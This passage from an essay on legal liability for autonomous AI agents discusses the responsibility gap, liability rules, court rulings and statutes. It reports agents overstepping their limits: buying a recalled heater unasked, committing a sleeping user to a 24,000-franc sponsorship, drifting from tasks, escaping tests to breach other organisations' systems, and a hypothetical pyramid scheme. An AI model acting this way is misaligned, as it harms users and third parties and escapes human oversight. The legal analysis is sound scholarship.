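The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's faults because the manufacturer could have predicted and prevented them. A machine that learns can behave in ways its maker could not foresee or control, so blaming the maker seems unfair. According to Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

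One reply is that choosing to run an unpredictable system is itself an act. The landlord chose to let software buy a heater without asking her, even though she did not choose which one. Someone who knows that a system may do unexpected things and still lets it spend money has knowingly taken a risk that may fall on other people.

European data-protection regulators already reason this way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that decides to use an agent has decided how to process people's data, so it is responsible for what the agent does with that data. The Dutch tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate when its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, but the Dutch regulator rejected that defence.

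This reply has a limit, as Reed and colleagues also point out, because the law does not make people answer for everything their tools or helpers do. Liability usually depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. The landlord could not have foreseen carbon monoxide poisoning in particular, but she could have foreseen that an unsupervised shopping agent might buy something unsafe. Most of Matthias's gap disappears if it is enough to foresee the general kind of risk, but the gap is wide if the law requires her to foresee the particular mistake.

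Courts can probably accept that harm from AI agents is foreseeable in general, since the agents' failures are now well known. But Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that this establishes only that somebody owed a duty of care. It doesn't determine how to divide the fault between a user and a developer who could both have foreseen the harm.

### Four ways to assign the loss

A court or legislature could apply any of four rules to the tenant's claim.

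| Rule | What the tenant must prove | Who may still go without compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator answers for the agent as for an employee | The agent was doing the landlord's errand, and did it in a way that would be wrongful in a person | Victims of an anonymous or penniless operator, or of an agent that left its task altogether |
| The developer answers for a defective product | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Victims of a sound agent with bad instructions; often, people who lost only money or reputation |
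| Each party answers for its own negligence | A particular party owed a duty, took too little care and so caused the injury | Victims of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented |
| Strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance | The agent caused the injury | Victims of uninsured or untraceable agents, unless a fund covers them |

Treating the AI agent like an employee would help the tenant a good deal. A human assistant who bought a heater after reading that it had been recalled would have been careless, and the assistant's employer would have to pay even if the employer had done nothing wrong. But this kind of liability needs a wrongdoer whose acts the employer answers for, and the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. A court that followed the restatement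 might call the purchase the landlord's own act. That would favor the landlord, because the tenant would then have to prove that the landlord was careless.

In a product claim, the dispute moves to the design. The tenant might argue that the software should not have completed a purchase without approval, or that the model should not have ignored a recall notice it had read. The missing approval step is much easier to prove because anyone who examines the software can see it, while nobody may be able to explain why the model ignored the notice. The developer would reply that the landlord had asked not to be consulted, and that occasional mistakes alone do not make an agent defective.

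Negligence lets the tenant pursue everyone who was careless, including the tool provider with the month-old recall list. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate rule when reasonable care cannot remove the risk. In an invented example, one in every 100,000 purchases by a shopping agent causes a $200,000 injury, an average of $2 a purchase. A safety check costing 50 cents a purchase would halve the risk, preventing $1 of harm, so a careful company would install it. A second check would remove the rest of the risk but costs $1.50, more than the $1 of harm it would prevent. A court that weighs costs against benefits would not call the company negligent for leaving it out. Injuries would still cost an average of $1 a purchase, and the victims would bear all of it.

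Strict liability would move that $1 to the company, which could insure against it and add the cost to its price. It would also remove the incentive not to look for harm. Calling platforms have this incentive, and Reed and colleagues see it in the monitoring of AI too.

Krook suggests a partly strict liability rule for users, modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal may be liable without fault. A user who knew that an agent had dangerous tendencies would be liable for the harm it caused. Krook concedes that the rule would probably not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before, so its first victim might get no compensation.

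The case for strict liability is strongest for businesses that run many agents, because they can buy insurance and spread the cost over their customers. It is weaker for a hobbyist, who may be uninsured and unable to pay. None of the four rules helps a victim who cannot find the operator and has no claim against anyone else, so some proposals add a guarantee fund.

### Dividing liability by the record of a plan

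Yao proposes a different method, which starts from the log of what the user and the agent each planned. It borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains action through people's plans. He argues that two people act together only if, among other things, their plans for the job fit together and each responds to what the other does. Yao uses these conditions to find the point at which the agent stopped following a plan the user had accepted, then applies the legal doctrine that best fits that kind of departure from the plan. Yao does not claim that software shares intentions with its user.

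It classifies each harmful step, and not the incident as a whole, in one of these ways:

- A person who controls every step is using a tool, and ordinary product law applies.
- A person may set the goal while the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, for whose methods the client is usually not liable.
- A person may follow the agent's advice, as a lawyer does who files case citations that a chatbot supplied. The lawyer is mainly at fault if the software marked them as unverified, but the developer may be liable if it presented invented cases as real ones.
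- An agent may drift, pursuing an aim the user never set. Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private purposes. The user's liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 report in the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

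Yao would have a court put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal? Heyneman did, when he asked for access to Davos.
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one? It does, because sponsorship was a way of getting access.
3. Was the step within the permissions the user had given? The agent's settings would show whether he had let it make financial commitments.
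4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? It committed him to a large payment while he was asleep.

The second answer means that the agent did not drift from Heyneman's goal but chose a bad way to pursue it. Yao therefore applies the contractor comparison. A general request to arrange meetings does not authorise a five-figure commitment, so the developer, or whichever company supplied the agent or its tools, may be liable if it provided no spending cap or approval step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he would bear part of the loss.

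That result seems fair, but it doesn't quite follow from the contractor doctrine. A victim can sue a careless human contractor but not an AI agent, so Yao passes the agent's liability to the developer, a policy choice that needs its own defence. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the organisers could hold Heyneman to the deal under contract law. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, under which the user is bound unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that rule, much would depend on what the businessman knew about who or what he was negotiating with.

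Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. An agent should get approval before any high-risk act, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still on task, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A user who knowingly switches off the approvals takes on more of the blame, as the landlord did when she told the agent not to ask questions. The developer would still bear some of it, because the waiver does not cover every serious act the agent might take. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may start approving everything by habit.

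The method depends on the log, which the party with the most to lose often controls. If that party failed to keep proper records, Yao would let the court infer that the missing records would have counted against it, or require it to disprove its liability. This could work well against a company that runs agents on its own servers. It fails against the anonymous operator who released the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because a victim can't collect damages from someone unidentified. It would also be unfair to the developer of a downloaded model, who never controlled the logging. Yao concedes that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is unavailable.

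### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled yet on who is liable when an agent harms an outsider without being told to, though courts have ruled on narrower questions. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and breached other organisations' systems. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found that nobody was sure who was liable.

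The most important ruling concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, complaining that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled that order because Amazon was unlikely to win. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the assistant's help. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

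The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court left open that a company might itself be gaining access if it controlled its agent more closely, or if its own servers contacted the website. Two agents could therefore do the same shopping, yet the law could treat the user as gaining access in one case and the company in the other. This is a sensible reading of "access" in a hacking statute, but it would be a poor test of who should compensate an injured person.

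The judges seem to have agreed. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), but declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its actions in other contexts, including injury claims. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Yet if the user is the one gaining access, a website can pursue the user, and the court noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the ruling on Meta's advertising tools, commented alongside McCarthy that a software provider may at some point become the responsible party, but that nobody has yet defined that point.

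In *Mobley v. Workday*, "agent" has its older legal meaning of a person or company acting for another. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that every employer turned him down, often within minutes and before any human there had opened his file. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent and could therefore be liable under anti-discrimination law. FMG Law takes a June 2026 ruling as a sign that courts might not excuse a vendor simply because the employer makes the final decision. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The case matters for AI agents because it offers a way to hold the supplier liable when a business hands over a decision, although it depends on statutes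 that expressly cover employers' agents.

Also in June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google both built and ran the system, so the court did not have to choose between developer and operator. The summaries also only inform people and do not take actions as an agent does.

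### Statutes and a draft bill

Legislatures have begun to answer some of the questions that courts have left open.

| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
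| EU AI Act | Sets safety and record-keeping duties along the supply chain | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025; most duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US SAFE AI Act | Would make developers liable for their models' unintended acts against third parties | Discussion draft |

AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system, so it covers both the landlord and the companies behind her agent. It does not give the tenant a new claim, but it prevents them all from defending against the tenant's claim by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains the rule, still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of others. The software maker could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen this purchase, which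 is another form of Matthias's argument.

The EU directive goes further by treating software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that American courts still dispute. A person who suffers an injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The preamble also addresses Matthias's point almost directly by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for that behaviour.

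Some victims would still get no compensation under the directive. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A claim by a European in Shambaugh's position would probably fail on both grounds. A manufacturer may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. Developers of unpredictable systems are likely to use this defence.

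The AI Act regulates conduct but does not itself compensate anyone. Reed and colleagues describe the duties it places on those who develop and use AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing and pass information to the companies that adapt them. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also evaluate it, build safeguards and report serious incidents. Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and suspend it if risks emerge. A shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the landlord would have none of these duties.

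Reed and colleagues see a weakness in the information duty. A developer can describe a model's general faults but cannot predict how each customer will use it, and the customer, who knows the use, may never learn of the faults. The Act can still help a victim indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

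The American draft comes closest to filling Matthias's gap, because it would make developers liable for acts they did not intend. But if the victim also had to show that the developer had been careless, the draft would add little to existing negligence law.

### Indemnities, caps and insurance

Contracts can shift a loss to another party after a court has assigned it. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from another. In their business terms of mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend customers against claims that their services infringed intellectual property. Both generally limited their liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. In return, customers had to cover the developer against certain third-party claims, such as those resulting from use that broke the developer's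 rules.

Suppose a small firm pays a developer $20,000 a year on such terms, and the firm's agent wipes a supplier's records, causing a $500,000 loss. The supplier sues the firm and wins. Even if a fault in the model was the main cause, the firm can recover at most $20,000 from the developer, and the promise about intellectual property doesn't cover this loss. The supplier, which never agreed to the cap, could sue the developer instead. But if the firm had broken the developer's rules, the developer could then demand that the firm repay it, though the firm might not have the money.

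Terms like these push losses towards the operator, who usually knows the least about the model's faults. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small firm or a landlord normally has to accept the standard ones.

Insurance can fill part of the gap. HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao expects different policies to cover different failures: product liability insurance when an agent chose a harmful means to its user's goal, professional cover when it gave bad advice, and special AI cover when it drifted. Insurers could charge less for agents that ask for approval and keep good logs, which would ease Steven Shavell's concern that insured people take less care. But insurers have little history to help them price the risk, so early policies may be expensive or exclude the most autonomous agents.

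### When an agent recruits people

Criminal law is harder to apply than the law of compensation because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook, who writes mainly about English law, considers agents that hire people through online job platforms. An agent has already used one such site, RentAHuman, to advertise for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to plan a bank robbery. The agent hires one person to rent a van, another to drive it to an address and a third to teach the user to pick locks. Each job is lawful in itself, and none of the workers knows about the robbery. English law calls such workers innocent agents. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The man was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. Likewise, the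 user is guilty of the robbery, but the workers are not.

A worker who knows the essential facts can be guilty as an accessory, and Krook thinks someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be too. Paul Carpenter, who made the fake Biden recording, was in a similar position.

The harder case is an agent that does something criminal nobody asked for. In Krook's example, a user types "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run its meetings. Possibly nobody is guilty, because the user and the developer intended no crime, the workers may not understand the business, and the agent is not a legal person.

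Krook examines four parties in each of five scenarios and finds the party clearly liable in only one of the 20 cases. In 10 others, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in the remaining nine the party is not liable. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the 20 cases concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be guilty in any scenario. Others concern users whom the police cannot identify, but someone who orders a crime anonymously is still guilty of it, even if never caught. The actual gap is limited to crimes that no human intended or knew about.

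Part of Krook's analysis also relies on a test that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Krook writes that a user who orders one crime is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. Since *Jogee*, foresight is only evidence of what the user intended, so a user whose agent goes further than ordered is somewhat safer from prosecution than Krook suggests.

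Krook would not fill the gap by punishing the software, since a user could open a new session and start again. One proposal would make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, though that could catch researchers who are testing them. For developers, Krook draws on Australian law, which lets courts infer a company's state of mind from the systems it operates. A company that released an agent with hardly any testing could count as reckless even if no single employee was. This is a promising answer to the problem of many hands, because prosecutors would not need to find one person who knew everything.

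The proposal to hold hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks is much less attractive. These workers see the least of the plan and may earn only a few dollars from it. When the user is anonymous, they may also be the only people the police can find, so prosecutors would be tempted to charge them first.
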